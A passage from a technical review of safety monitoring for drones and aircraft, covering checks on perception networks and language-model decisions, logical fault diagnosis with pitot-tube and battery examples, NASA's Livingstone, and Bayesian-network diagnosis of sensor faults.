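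In 72 simulated scenes, the system chose a point inside the hand-marked safe zone 61 times. The best of four alternatives did so 57 times, a small difference for a test of this size. A small vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, did so 37 times. Processing each frame took about a second on a computer that a drone could carry, and the rules took only 20 milliseconds of that.

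Most of the failures came from wrong labels. In one scene the network labelled a paved landing area as gravel and some pipes as paved area. The rules were then correctly applied to false facts, much as the ScanEagle's autopilot worked correctly with a false airspeed. Reliably catching this kind of error takes evidence from outside the network, such as a second perception model or a map, rather than more rules about the same labels.

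### Comparing the camera with a map

*A Concept for Increasing Trustworthiness in Deep Learning Perception for UAS* (Schmidt, Rüter and colleagues, 2025), from the German Aerospace Center, proposes a map-based monitor for two networks. One network labels each pixel as part of a street, a building or another fixed feature, and the other detects moving objects such as cars and people. A route planner uses their outputs to avoid danger on the ground.

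For fixed features, the monitor first has to line up the image with the map. A satellite position can be wrong by up to 5 metres, so the monitor slides the labelled image over a slightly larger area of the map and keeps the best match. It then compares the two pixel by pixel, one category at a time:

Pl = (S ⊙ M) × W

S is 1 where the network assigns the category and 0 elsewhere, and M is the same for the map. The symbol ⊙ gives 1 if the two values are equal and 0 if they differ. W is a weight that falls from 1 at the centre of an object to 0 at its outline, because networks often mislabel pixels near edges. If the network and the map both show a building, a pixel in the middle of the roof scores 1, and one near the wall might score 0.2. If only one of them shows a building, the pixel scores 0 wherever it is.

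A low score can therefore mean that the network is wrong, the pixel is near an edge, or the map is out of date. An outdated map is a problem because the camera is there partly to detect changes on the ground. Schmidt and colleagues give the examples of rebuilt buildings and rivers that change shape after heavy rain. A new building that the network labels correctly would score 0 across its whole roof, so the planner should treat the score as a reason for caution, not as permission to ignore the building. Correct labels will also look implausible if the satellite position is wrong by more than the search area allows.

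Cars and people are not on the map, so the monitor scores them by what is near them. Before the flight, software goes through the map and works out how often each type of feature lies within a set distance of each other type. The results need not be symmetrical. For example, 95% of street lights might have a street within 3 metres, while only 5% of streets have a street light that close. Engineers then add likelihoods for moving objects by hand, such as 80% for a person on a pavement and 10% for a person on top of a building. The score for a detected object o is the average over the nearby features e:

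Pl(o) = Σ R(o, e) / (number of nearby features with R(o, e) > 0)

R(o, e) is the likelihood for that pair. If the network detects a person near two features with likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.1, the score is (0.8 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.45.

The formula leaves a feature out of the count when its likelihood is zero, which can raise the score. If an engineer decides the second combination is impossible and changes its likelihood from 0.1 to 0, the score rises from 0.45 to 0.8. If every nearby feature has a likelihood of zero, the formula divides zero by zero and gives no score. Counting every nearby feature would give 0.4 in the first case and 0 in the second. Schmidt and colleagues say engineers should evaluate other ways of combining the likelihoods.

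A larger problem is that the score measures how usual a detection is, and real people are sometimes in unusual places. A roofer at work would score about 0.1, while a pavement bollard that the network mistakes for a person would score 0.8. For a planner that tries to avoid people, ignoring the roofer is a much worse mistake than avoiding the bollard. It would be safer for the drone to respond to a low score by taking another look and keeping its distance in the meantime.

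The paper presents a concept with no test results and leaves open whether the monitor would make perception more trustworthy. Later work gives some support to the lining-up step. *Vision-based Self-Localization for UAVs using Semantic Features and OpenStreetMap* (2025), by Schmidt, Rüter and two colleagues, matches labelled images to a public map to work out a drone's position. Its accuracy was similar to satellite navigation, even where the map was partly wrong. It does not test the plausibility scores, and nobody appears to have published a test of those since.

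### Decisions by language models

A map can show that a label is unlikely, but a plan can be bad even when every label is right. This matters more as researchers use large language models, which generate text, and vision-language models to decide what a drone should do. Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations*, study drones that search for missing people. When a drone finds a possible clue, such as a pair of broken glasses, a pipeline built on OpenAI's GPT-4o handles it in four stages:

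1. It describes the object in the image.
2. It rates how relevant the object is to the missing person.
3. It proposes areas to search next.
4. It decides whether the same drone should go, whether the task should join a shared queue, or whether a human should decide.

A geofence would not stop this pipeline from sending a drone to the wrong side of a river, because the flight itself would be safe. The search would only waste time that the missing person may not have. A Cognition Envelope is a check on the decision itself. Its formal definition has five parts:

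| Part | Meaning | In the search |
|---|---|---|
| d | The proposed decision | The areas to search next |
| e | Evidence from outside the model | Terrain, last known position, time since then |
| M | An external model that evaluates d using e | A lost-person model and a cost check |
| s | The resulting signal | How the proposed area ranks against the others |
| G | The rule that acts on the signal | Accept, alert a human or reject |

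The language model could instead criticise its own plan, as many systems do, but the criticism would then come from the same process as the plan. If the model has mistaken an old boot for a child's mitten, its review may repeat the mistake. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues therefore think an external check is essential, but they did not compare the two approaches, so their study does not show how much better an external check is.

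### The lost-person model

The external model divides the search region into small cells and estimates the probability that the person is in each one:

p = R × A

R is reachability. The model calculates how long the person would take to walk to the cell from their last known position, allowing for terrain, slope, water, age and fitness. Cells the person could have reached in the time available get a high value, and the value falls gradually for cells that would take longer to reach. A is affinity, which is higher near features that tend to attract lost people, such as trails, roads and shorelines.

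The drones search named areas made up of many cells, so the model averages p over the unsearched cells in each area. This keeps a large forest from outranking a short stretch of trail just because it is bigger. The model then scales the averages to add up to 1. Relevant clues raise the probability nearby, and an unsuccessful search lowers it.

The gate uses two numbers. One is the area's rank among all areas, from 1 for the most likely to 0 for the least. The other is the area's score divided by the top score. The gate accepts a plan only if both numbers reach their limits. If only one reaches a separate limit, a human reviews the plan.

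The limits for acceptance depend on how certain the model is. Suppose three areas score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the language model proposes the second, which has a rank of 0.5 and a ratio of 0.6. The scores are fairly even, so the uncertainty (normalised entropy, which runs from 0 to 1) is 0.94. If both limits run from 0.8 when the model is certain to 0.4 when it is completely uncertain, they are 0.43 here, and the gate accepts the plan. With scores of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, the uncertainty is 0.36 and the limits are 0.66. The gate does not accept the second area in this case, because its rank is still 0.5 and its ratio is 0.07, both below the limits.

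The gate therefore accepts plans more easily when the lost-person model is less certain. That is reasonable in a search, where trying one of several equally likely areas does little harm. It would be a bad rule for choosing a landing site, where uncertainty is a reason for caution.

A much simpler check limits the time and battery power that a plan may use. It matters most for distant clues, but the paper gives no separate results for it.

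### What the tests measured

The team wrote ten search scenarios in five regions of the United States, half of them based on real searches. Each had seven versions, with changes such as a damaged clue, an irrelevant clue, different weather or a clue far from the expected area. Testing each version with five times since the last sighting gave 350 tests, although the total in the analysis of the gate is 360.

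| Stage | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the clue and rating its relevance | 60 | 57 correct: all 10 irrelevant clues rejected, 47 of 50 relevant ones recognised |
| Plans after a clue in the expected area | 240 | 53% accepted, 43% sent to a human as alerts, 5% rejected |
| Plans after a clue far away | 120 | 26% accepted, 30% sent to a human as alerts, 44% rejected |

In one scenario, a bird flew in front of the camera and hid most of the clue. In another, the pipeline did not recognise that campfire smoke could be a sign of a lost hiker. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues conclude that the first two stages need little external checking and that the planning stages need it most. The first conclusion rests on few cases. Even with ten correct rejections out of ten, the true error rate could be as high as about 30%.

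The gate's percentages show only how often it agreed with the language model. The study had no reference answers for the plans, so it cannot show how many of the rejected plans were wrong.

The percentages in the table come from runs in which the team did not update the lost-person model with the new clue. When the team updated the model first, the gate accepted more plans in both groups. However, the update depends on the language model's judgement that the clue is relevant. If the language model mistakes a red leaf for a mitten, the probability rises around the leaf, and the gate becomes more likely to accept a plan to search there. The check is then no longer fully independent of the language model, and the paper warns that shared evidence can cause confirmation bias.

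GPT-4o is also several generations old. Current models would probably describe and rate the clues better, so the results for the first two stages are a poor guide to what a drone could do today. The lost-person model is less affected because it calculates walking times and probabilities the same way whichever language model proposes the plan.

### When a check blocks a good decision

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader design, with two gates, for robots that use large pretrained models. A decision gate checks each plan before the robot starts and can require a new one, much like a Cognition Envelope. An action gate then adjusts or blocks individual movements to prevent collisions and other physical harm. Both gates are needed because a collision filter cannot recognize that a soft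 toy should not go on a hot stove, and a language model is too slow to prevent a collision.

Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues use terrain data and walking speeds for checking, whereas Kim and colleagues also allow a second language model to act as critic. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models from different companies may share training data and so make the same mistakes. They argue for a design and report no experiments.

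It also explains how several sensible checks can together leave a system able to do very little. If three independent checks each block 10% of good decisions, together they block 27%. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A strict rule against hot objects near children would stop the robot at once, leaving it holding the pan next to the child. Kim and colleagues would let the decision gate approve the movement if the action gate can keep the pan a metre from the child, instead of the usual 0.3 metres. The robot could then slow down, go round the child and put the pan down further away.

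The distant clues in the search study raise the same problem. A lost child may have accepted a lift, or the last reported sighting may have been wrong. A mitten several kilometres away would then be the best evidence available, because it was unlikely under the lost-person model. Without an update, the gate rejected 44% of the plans that followed such clues.

In the search system, a rejected plan goes to a human while the drone continues its current task, so a rejection usually causes only a delay. This depends on someone having time to review the plan. Even when the clue was in the expected area, the gate accepted only about half of the plans without an update, and an operator with several drones would have to review the rest.

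## Inferring the cause with logic

A failed check shows that an output is probably wrong, but the right response often depends on the cause. If a blocked pitot tube has produced a false airspeed, the aircraft can switch to a second tube, but this will not help if the fault is in a computer that processes the pressure from both. Logical diagnosis uses a written description of how the system works to infer possible causes from failed checks.

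### Explanations that imply the observation

Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, give the standard formal definition of abduction. It starts with a theory T (the rules of the system), an observation O, and a list of assumptions that the program may make without proof, called abducibles. An explanation E is a set of these assumptions for which

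T ∪ E ⊨ O

T ∪ E is consistent

In words, the rules and the assumptions together imply the observation, and they do not contradict each other. The second condition is necessary because contradictory statements imply everything and would therefore explain any observation.

Suppose an aircraft is climbing and its airspeed reading rises. Under the theory's two relevant rules, the reading rises if the pitot tube is blocked during a climb, and it also rises if the aircraft is accelerating. "Blocked", "accelerating" and the two together are therefore all explanations. If the theory also has a rule that acceleration raises the ground speed, and GPS shows a steady ground speed, then "accelerating" contradicts the facts and only "blocked" remains.

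Several explanations usually remain because different causes can have the same effect. Adding an unnecessary assumption to a good explanation also tends to produce another valid one. Minimality rejects any explanation that still works without one of its assumptions. A stricter rule keeps only the explanations with the fewest assumptions. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) illustrates the difference between the two rules with a small circuit.

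### Components that cannot all be healthy

Abduction needs rules that describe the effects of each fault. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, and de Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, independently developed consistency-based diagnosis, which needs only a description of correct behaviour. It starts by assuming that every component is healthy. If that contradicts the observations, it withdraws the assumption for as few components as possible to remove the contradiction.

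In Reiter's notation, SD is the system description, OBS the observations, and AB(c) means that component c is abnormal. A diagnosis is a minimal set of components Δ for which

SD ∪ OBS ∪ {AB(c) : c ∈ Δ} ∪ {¬AB(c) : c ∉ Δ}

is consistent. To find such sets, a program first looks for conflicts. A conflict set is a group of components that cannot all be healthy, given the observations. At least one member of every conflict must therefore be faulty. A set that includes a member of every conflict is called a hitting set, and Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets. Decoding the results of mutual tests between processors is a similar problem, with failed tests in place of contradictions.

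### Two pitot tubes and one computer

Suppose an aircraft has two pitot tubes, both connected to one air-data computer, which calculates a separate airspeed from each. In level flight the two airspeeds are 75 and 76 knots, while GPS gives a ground speed of 50 knots. The wind never exceeds 15 knots, so the true airspeed should be between 35 and 65 knots. Assume for now that the GPS speed and the wind limit are right.

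The system description needs two rules. If tube 1 and the computer are healthy, the first airspeed is within 15 knots of the ground speed. If tube 2 and the computer are healthy, the second one is too. Both airspeeds break the limit, which gives two conflict sets:

{tube 1, computer} and {tube 2, computer}

Three components can be healthy or faulty in eight combinations.

| Assumed faulty | What still contradicts the GPS speed | Result |
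|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Both airspeeds | Ruled out |
| Tube 1 | The second airspeed | Ruled out |
| Tube 2 | The first airspeed | Ruled out |
| Computer | Nothing | Minimal diagnosis |
| Both tubes | Nothing | Minimal diagnosis |
| Computer and one or both tubes | Nothing | Possible, but not minimal |

De Kleer and Williams's method reaches the same answer without listing every combination. It gets two candidates from the first conflict, {tube 1} and {computer}. The second conflict includes the computer, so {computer} remains a candidate. {Tube 1} does not explain the second conflict, so the program extends it with each member of that conflict, giving {tube 1, tube 2} and {tube 1, computer}. It drops {tube 1, computer} because {computer} alone explains both conflicts.

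A computer fault is the simpler explanation because it requires only one failure. Reiter notes that engineers prefer single faults because they expect components to fail independently, but two tubes in the same rain may fail together. If the engineer adds "icing" as a possible cause, with a rule that icing blocks both tubes, an abductive program can explain both readings with one assumption. The number of assumptions in an explanation therefore depends partly on how the engineer wrote the model.

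To separate the two diagnoses, the aircraft needs an observation that bypasses the computer, such as the pressure in tube 1 measured by a separate sensor:

- **The pressure corresponds to 50 knots.** The computer received a correct input and calculated 75 knots from it, so the computer is faulty. The only minimal diagnosis is {computer}.
- **The pressure corresponds to 75 knots.** Tube 1 is faulty. This leaves two minimal diagnoses, {tube 1, tube 2} and {tube 1, computer}, because something must still explain the second airspeed. Measuring the pressure in tube 2 would decide between them.

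The second case shows that a measurement can create a new diagnosis as well as eliminate old ones. {Computer} no longer explains all the observations, and {tube 1, computer} replaces it. Reiter proved that, if every existing diagnosis predicts the result of a measurement one way or the other, any new diagnosis consists of a disproved one plus at least one more component.

A third tube connected to the same computer would be less useful. If it also gave 75 knots, there would still be two possible diagnoses, {computer} and {tube 1, tube 2, tube 3}.

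De Kleer and Williams's program can choose the next measurement, using each component's failure probability to estimate which one would narrow the candidates most. If an aircraft lacks the sensor for that measurement, it can sometimes act instead. *Applying Active Diagnosis to Space Systems by On-Board Control Procedures* (2019) proposes planning a series of actions that make an ambiguous fault identifiable. An aircraft could, for example, turn up the heating in tube 1. If the first airspeed then returned to normal, ice in the tube would be the likely cause.

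### What each method must know

The two methods can give different diagnoses for the same evidence. Poole compares them in *Normality and Faults in Logic-Based Diagnosis* using two batteries in series. A healthy battery supplies between 1.2 and 1.6 volts, a flat one between 0.3 and 1.2, and a shorted one zero.

Suppose the two batteries together supply 0.9 volts. Two healthy ones would supply at least 2.4, so a consistency-based program that models only healthy batteries infers that battery 1 or battery 2 is abnormal. It can't rule out that only battery 1 is abnormal, even though battery 1 would then have to supply a negative voltage, which neither a flat nor a shorted battery does. An abductive program that models these two faults finds better explanations: both batteries are flat, or one is flat and the other shorted.

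If they supply 3.4 volts instead, the consistency-based program again concludes that one battery is abnormal, and this time it is right to leave the fault unspecified. The abductive program finds no explanation, because no combination of healthy, flat and shorted batteries supplies that much. Its engineers would have to add another fault to its model, such as overcharging.

Consistency-based diagnosis can also use fault models, but Poole found them harder to update than in abductive diagnosis. To identify specific faults, the program needs a rule that the listed faults are the only ones possible. If someone later discovers that a battery of the wrong size can also be fitted, that rule becomes false, and so does every rule that treats the voltages such a battery produces as proof of a flat battery. In the abductive version, the engineer adds one possible cause and one rule for its effect.

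These differences come more from what the models contain than from the direction of reasoning. Poole's *Representing Diagnosis Knowledge* shows how to express the same causal problem in either form and get the same answers. Consistency-based diagnosis is therefore a good starting point for an aircraft when engineers know how parts should work but have seen few failures. They can add fault models as they gain experience.

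Real sensors rarely produce contradictions as clear as those in the battery example. In *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, Tematelewo (2024) studied rain gauges, which report zero when debris blocks them. Zero is also the most common correct reading, so a zero from a single gauge is weak evidence of a blockage. Existing methods compared each gauge with others nearby and worked well for isolated blockages, but not for large clusters, where the neighbours were blocked too. Tematelewo combined consistency-based diagnosis with probabilities and considered all the gauges together. Two of the three resulting methods detected simulated clusters better than the existing methods did. This approach might help when rain or ice affects several sensors on an aircraft, but nobody appears to have tested it there.

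### Reconciling several perception models

Logical diagnosis can also help decide which neural network to trust. Rules that flag a network's likely errors usually also remove some correct detections. In *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models*, Leiva, Ngu and colleagues (2025) try to recover those detections by combining several networks in conditions that none of them was trained for.

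Each network has its own error rules, learned from its training data:

error(i, c, ω) ← network i labels object ω as class c, and a warning sign is present

The program can make assumptions of the form accept(i, c), which means that network i can be trusted when it reports class c. An object gets the label c if network i reports that class, the program assumes accept(i, c), and no error rule applies. Under the consistency constraint, one object cannot belong to two conflicting classes.

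Abduction normally looks for the fewest assumptions. Here the program looks for the set of assumptions H that keeps the most labels:

maximise Pred(H) subject to Inc(H) ≤ δ

Pred(H) is the number of labels, Inc(H) is the rate of conflicts between them, and δ is the highest rate allowed. Keeping the most labels means suspecting the fewest errors, which is reasonable if the networks are generally good.

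For example, suppose one network labels 40 objects as vehicles and another labels 30 as construction, with 10 objects in both groups. Accepting every label gives 70 labels and 10 conflicts. If the limit is five conflicts, the program could reject all the construction labels and keep the 40 vehicle labels. Stricter error rules might give a better solution by removing only eight construction labels, six of them on disputed objects, which would leave 62 labels and four conflicts.

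Leiva and colleagues solve the problem in two ways. An integer program finds the best solution using yes-or-no variables, but it can be slow for large problems. A faster heuristic search goes through each network-class pair in turn. It adds whichever set of labels increases the total most without exceeding the limit, and it never revisits a choice. If an object still has more than one label, both methods keep the label that a network assigned with the highest confidence.

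The team tested this on simulated aerial images of a city, with objects in four classes: pedestrians, vehicles, nature and construction. They trained six networks, one each for clear weather, rain, snow, fog, dust and falling leaves. The 15 test sets mixed these conditions at different strengths.

| Method | Mean F1, 15 test sets | F1 on the hardest set | F1 on the set with the largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
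| Majority vote | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Best single network | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Heuristic search | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Integer program | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.57 |

The integer program beat the best single network on every test set, with average relative gains of 13.6% in F1 and 16.6% in accuracy. The heuristic search beat the best single network on eight sets, matched it on three and did worse on four. Voting probably did badly because most of the networks were processing images from weather they had not been trained on, and they could outvote the network best suited to the image.

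The best single network is a demanding baseline, because an operator would not know in advance which one that was. However, the team appears to have chosen the conflict limit after seeing the test results, so performance in new conditions could be lower. An F1 of 0.47 is too low to rely on for avoiding people. The tests ran on powerful servers, so they do not show whether the method is fast enough for a drone.

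Like a comparator, the constraint can reveal an error only when the networks disagree, so if all six miss a pedestrian, the error goes undetected. The method also selects which network to rely on without identifying why the others are wrong, so it would not reveal that an aircraft's lens needs cleaning.

### Diagnosis on a satellite

The best-known flights of logical diagnosis software were in space. NASA's Ames Research Center developed Livingstone, which tracks each component's state, such as whether a cover is open or closed. It predicts how each command should change those states and compares the prediction with sensor readings. If the two disagree, it searches for component failures that would remove the contradiction. According to *A Model Based Approach to Reactive Self Configuring Systems*, Livingstone and two other programs guided a simulated spacecraft into orbit around Saturn despite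 at least half a dozen failures, including unexpected bugs in the simulator.

A first version of Livingstone flew on the Deep Space One probe in 1999. In 2004 NASA uploaded Livingstone 2 to a satellite called Earth Observing One, where it monitored the cameras and data recorder. *Lessons Learned in the Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing One Flight Experiment* (Hayden, Sweet and Shulman) reports that the team simulated faults in 17 scenarios and validated Livingstone 2's performance in 16. In two scenarios the software began with two possible explanations and discarded one when later readings contradicted it.

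In one scenario, a camera cover stayed shut because its power supply had failed. The model predicts that a cover without power will not move, so Livingstone identified the supply, not the cover, as faulty. The satellite's usual monitors, by contrast, mostly checked one value at a time, so a power failure could set off many alarms without showing their common cause.

Livingstone 2 then ran for at least 143 days in total, during which none of the components it monitored failed. The trial therefore provides evidence about false alarms but not about diagnosing real faults. Livingstone 2 raised false alarms on two occasions. Its reasoning was sound both times, but information about commands was missing or late. In one case, it detected a change in the recorder's state but had not received the command that caused it. In the other, an overloaded processor reported the effect of a command before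 the command itself.

Several of Livingstone's limitations would matter more on an aircraft. It could represent a valve as open or closed, but not a quantity that changes continuously, so the team left out attitude control and power. It could not recognise when an intermittent fault had cleared. It also waited between 8 and 40 seconds for sensor data after a command, mainly because the satellite's processor was slow. A modern computer would shorten that delay, but even a few seconds are a long time in a stall like the ScanEagle's. The first two limitations would also apply to the ScanEagle's fault, which was intermittent and involved airspeed, a continuous quantity.

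NASA had also planned to use Livingstone 2 on the X-34, an uncrewed reusable launch vehicle, but cancelled the programme before the vehicle flew. The team finished the experiment with simulated data. In *Intrinsic Hurdles in Applying Automated Diagnosis and Recovery to Spacecraft*, Kurien and R-Moreno (2010) drew on experience from several testbeds and flight experiments and wrote that the benefits in operation had not matched their expectations.

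Recent work with logic programming on drones is mostly about planning. In *Complex Autonomous UAV Task Execution and Decision-Making With s(CASP)* (2026), Kimbrell, Tudor and colleagues used a logic program to control a drone in a simulated city, where it inspected objects, sprayed garden beds and delivered packages. The program took about 1.3 seconds to choose each action and could give the reasons for its choice. But it received perfect information about the drone's surroundings from the simulator and did not diagnose faults in the aircraft. Engineers could add diagnosis because s(CASP) supports abduction, but the 2014 system that infers a broken radio node from lost contact is closer to fault diagnosis.

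### Too many candidates and missing causes

The number of combinations of faults doubles with every component. Five components give 32 combinations, and 50 give more than a million billion. Programs reduce the work by storing only minimal diagnoses and looking for small ones first. With 50 components, only 1,275 combinations have one or two faults. Reiter's algorithm also avoids calculating conflicts it does not need. For a circuit with five components and 12 possible conflict sets, it could find every diagnosis from two of those sets.

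Even minimal diagnoses can become too numerous. Ten conflicts of three components each, with no component in more than one conflict, have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, minimal diagnoses, each with ten faults. If the cause is a power supply that all these components share, adding the supply to the model puts it in every conflict and gives a diagnosis with a single fault. If the supply is missing from the model, a program that stops searching at two faults finds no explanation.

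Reiter acknowledged that the theory needs a fixed list of components that might fail. It could not handle an accidental connection between two wires, for example, because the connection is not a component in the design. Hamscher and Davis (1987), in *Issues in Model Based Troubleshooting*, considered the diagnosis of simple, unchanging devices largely solved. They saw remaining problems with devices that are complex, change over time or fail in ways the program does not consider. De Kleer and Williams's program also assumed that components do not change their behaviour during diagnosis, so it could not handle a blockage that comes and goes.

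The assumptions in the two-tube example could also be wrong. Suppose every component is healthy, but the aircraft is flying into a 25-knot headwind, which is stronger than the assumed maximum. Its true airspeed is 75 knots and its ground speed is 50. The program would first list a faulty computer or two faulty tubes as possible causes. It would then check the pressure measurements, find that both corresponded to about 75 knots, and diagnose two faulty tubes. It might therefore tell the aircraft to ignore two correct airspeeds. If the engineer had listed the GPS receiver and the wind limit as things that could be wrong, either one alone could have explained the mismatch. The pressure measurements would have ruled out a fault in the computer alone, leaving the wind limit, the GPS receiver or both tubes as possible explanations.

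## Inferring the cause with probabilities

Logic can narrow down the causes of a failed check, but it often leaves more than one. In the example with two pitot tubes and one air-data computer, either a faulty computer or two faulty tubes could explain the high airspeeds. If the aircraft can't take another measurement, it has to work out which explanation is more likely.

### Ranking the explanations

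Bayes' rule combines how common a cause is with how well it explains the evidence. For a cause c and evidence e,

P(c | e) = P(e | c) × P(c) / P(e)

P(c) is the prior, the probability of the cause before the evidence arrived. P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if that cause is present. Multiplying the two and dividing by P(e), the overall probability of the evidence, gives the posterior, P(c | e).

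Suppose the computer fails on one flight in 100,000 and each tube blocks on one flight in 1,000. If the tubes block independently, both block on one flight in a million. Assume that either explanation would always produce the two high airspeeds. A computer fault is then ten times as likely as a double blockage, so its posterior probability is 10/11, or about 91%.

Now suppose that ice blocks both tubes on one flight in 10,000. The table shows how the posteriors change when icing is added to the model, and then when a headwind above the assumed 15-knot limit is also added.

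| Cause | Chance per flight | Original model | Icing added | Headwind also added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer fault | 1 in 100,000 | 91% | 9% | 0.9% |
| Tubes block independently | 1 in 1,000,000 | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Ice blocks both tubes | 1 in 10,000 | – | 90% | 9% |
| Strong headwind, no fault | 1 in 1,000 | – | – | 90% |

Adding icing to the model reverses the diagnosis and raises the probability of blocked tubes to 91%. The original model multiplied 1/1,000 by 1/1,000, which is valid only if no single cause can block both tubes. Watchkeeper's designers made a similar assumption about its two probes. Icing need only be more likely than about 1 in 110,000 for blocked tubes to become the better explanation, and few operators have enough flights to measure such a low rate.

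The diagnosis reverses again in the last column, because both airspeeds may be correct. Bayes' rule divides the probability among the causes in the model, so leaving out a cause makes the others look more likely than they are.

Knowing the weather would also help. The 1 in 10,000 chance of icing is an average over all flights. In cloud near freezing, the chance might be 1 in 100, which would raise the probability of blocked tubes to 99.9% if strong wind is ruled out. On a warm, dry day, the chance of icing would be close to zero, and the computer would again be the likely cause, at 91%.

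### A network of causes and symptoms

An aircraft has too many parts and sensors for an engineer to list every combination of their states by hand. A Bayesian network organises the calculation as a diagram, with a node for each quantity and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Some nodes represent the health of a component and others symptoms, such as a high temperature reading. Each node with causes in the diagram has a conditional probability table, which gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of its direct causes' states. A node with no causes in the diagram has only a prior.

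The probability of any complete set of states is the product of one entry from each table:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | causes of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | causes of xₙ)

When symptoms appear, the program sets the nodes for those symptoms to their observed values. It then adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of node values that are still possible and calculates, for each component, the share of that total in which the component is faulty.

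Schumann, Rozier and colleagues, in *Towards Real-time, On-board, Hardware-supported Sensor and Software Health Management* (2013), give a small example for NASA's Swift. A laser altimeter and a barometric altimeter each indicate whether the aircraft is climbing or descending, and an inertial unit provides a third opinion. The tables contain these probabilities:

- The aircraft is equally likely to be climbing or descending.
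- The laser altimeter is healthy with probability 0.7 and the barometric one with probability 0.9.
- A healthy altimeter always gives the right direction, and a failed one gives either direction with probability 0.5.
- The inertial unit gives the right direction with probability 0.7, the wrong one with probability 0.1, and is otherwise undecided.

Suppose the laser altimeter indicates a descent while the other two indicate a climb. Four combinations could produce these readings.

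| True direction | Laser | Barometric | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | Failed | Healthy | 0.5 × 0.7 × (0.3 × 0.5) × 0.9 | 0.0473 |
| Climb | Failed | Failed | 0.5 × 0.7 × (0.3 × 0.5) × (0.1 × 0.5) | 0.0026 |
| Descent | Healthy | Failed | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.7 × (0.1 × 0.5) | 0.0018 |
| Descent | Failed | Failed | 0.5 × 0.1 × (0.3 × 0.5) × (0.1 × 0.5) | 0.0004 |

The total probability is 0.052, and combinations in which the laser altimeter has failed make up 97% of it. Without the inertial unit, that share would be 81%. The barometric altimeter's probability of failure falls only slightly, from 10% to 9%.

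The laser altimeter failed for a time on one of Swift's test flights. When Schumann and colleagues replayed the recorded data on the ground, the network detected the outage. This is good evidence that the method works on real sensor data, but it comes from only one fault in one flight. The network also has no state for level flight, when noise could make two healthy altimeters indicate opposite directions.

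The calculations were fast enough. A compiler turns the network into a fixed series of additions and multiplications, so engineers know in advance how long each update will take. The altimeter network could run 660 times a second on a configurable chip.

### Building the network from a failure analysis

Engineers can usually take many of the causes and effects from a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a design document that lists the ways each part can fail, the possible causes of each failure, and its effects. For example, an entry for a motor might list a worn bearing, which increases friction and makes the motor draw more current and heat up.

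Kulkarni and Schumann, in *Beyond Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (2025), describe how to turn an FMEA into a network:

1. Make a node for each cause, failure mode and effect.
2. Draw arrows from causes to failure modes, and from failure modes to effects.
3. Add nodes for the sensor readings that would reveal them.
4. Give each root cause a prior, and fill in a conditional table for every other node.

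The priors are easier to find than the conditional probabilities. If a bearing has a mean time to failure of 10,000 hours and fails at a constant rate, its chance of failing on a one-hour flight is about 1 in 10,000. The conditional tables require figures such as how often a worn bearing raises the current above the alarm threshold. Kulkarni and Schumann suggest using failure records, engineers' judgement, or mathematical methods that assume as little as possible beyond what is known.

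These tables should rarely contain a 0 or 1. A fault may appear even when none of its listed causes is present, because the list is incomplete or the detector has given a false alarm. It may also fail to appear when all of them are present, because the system has compensated or the detector has missed it. Each additional possible cause doubles the number of rows, so a fault with two causes needs four rows and one with ten needs 1,024.

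An FMEA usually considers failures one at a time. A network copied from it could therefore repeat the mistake in the pitot example by including each blocked tube but not the ice that blocks both. Engineers have to add shared causes from other sources, such as accident reports or a study of what the parts have in common.

Tematelewo points out that existing probabilistic methods all need fault models, whereas consistency-based diagnosis can work without them. An FMEA outlines those models, but someone still has to supply the numbers.

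### Why time matters

The altimeter network starts each update from the same 70% probability that the laser altimeter is healthy, without using the results of earlier updates. If all three sensors indicate a climb, this probability rises to 82%, and it stays there no matter how long they keep agreeing.

A symptom's meaning can also depend on timing. A short dip in battery voltage may be harmless, while the same low voltage lasting a minute indicates a fault. Some readings are normal just after a change of flight mode but not later. Two faults can also produce the same symptoms in different orders.

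A dynamic Bayesian network handles time by copying the network for each time step and drawing arrows from one copy to the next. The computing resources it needs grow with the number of copies. Kulkarni and Schumann give the example of ignoring low voltage that lasts up to 15 minutes, with one reading every 10 seconds. A timed rule needs to store only 90 numbers, but they say a dynamic network would need 90 copies of the network.

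That comparison is somewhat unfair to dynamic networks, because a program can carry its latest probabilities forward and keep only two copies of the network at a time. It would then need extra states to count how long the voltage had been low. Kulkarni and Schumann did not run a dynamic network, so they did not measure how much their design saves.

Their design leaves time to R2U2, the NASA system that checks timed rules, and keeps the network small:

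1. Software compares each reading with a threshold, for example ten times a second, to produce true-or-false values such as "battery voltage low".
2. R2U2 applies timed rules to these values.
3. The verdicts set the symptom nodes, and the network calculates how likely each fault is.
4. Selected probabilities go back to the first step, where timed rules can use them like any other reading.

The symptom nodes have a third state for R2U2's "maybe" verdicts, so the network can use a rule before the rule's time limit runs out. If a rule about climbing also requires a working motor controller, its verdict changes to "false" as soon as the controller fails.

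The feedback in step 4 lets a rule refer to an earlier diagnosis. For example, a rule might treat a lidar as bad only after its probability of being healthy has stayed below 0.5 for a minute. The 2013 work on Swift had already proposed a similar rule requiring a working laser altimeter below 1,000 feet.

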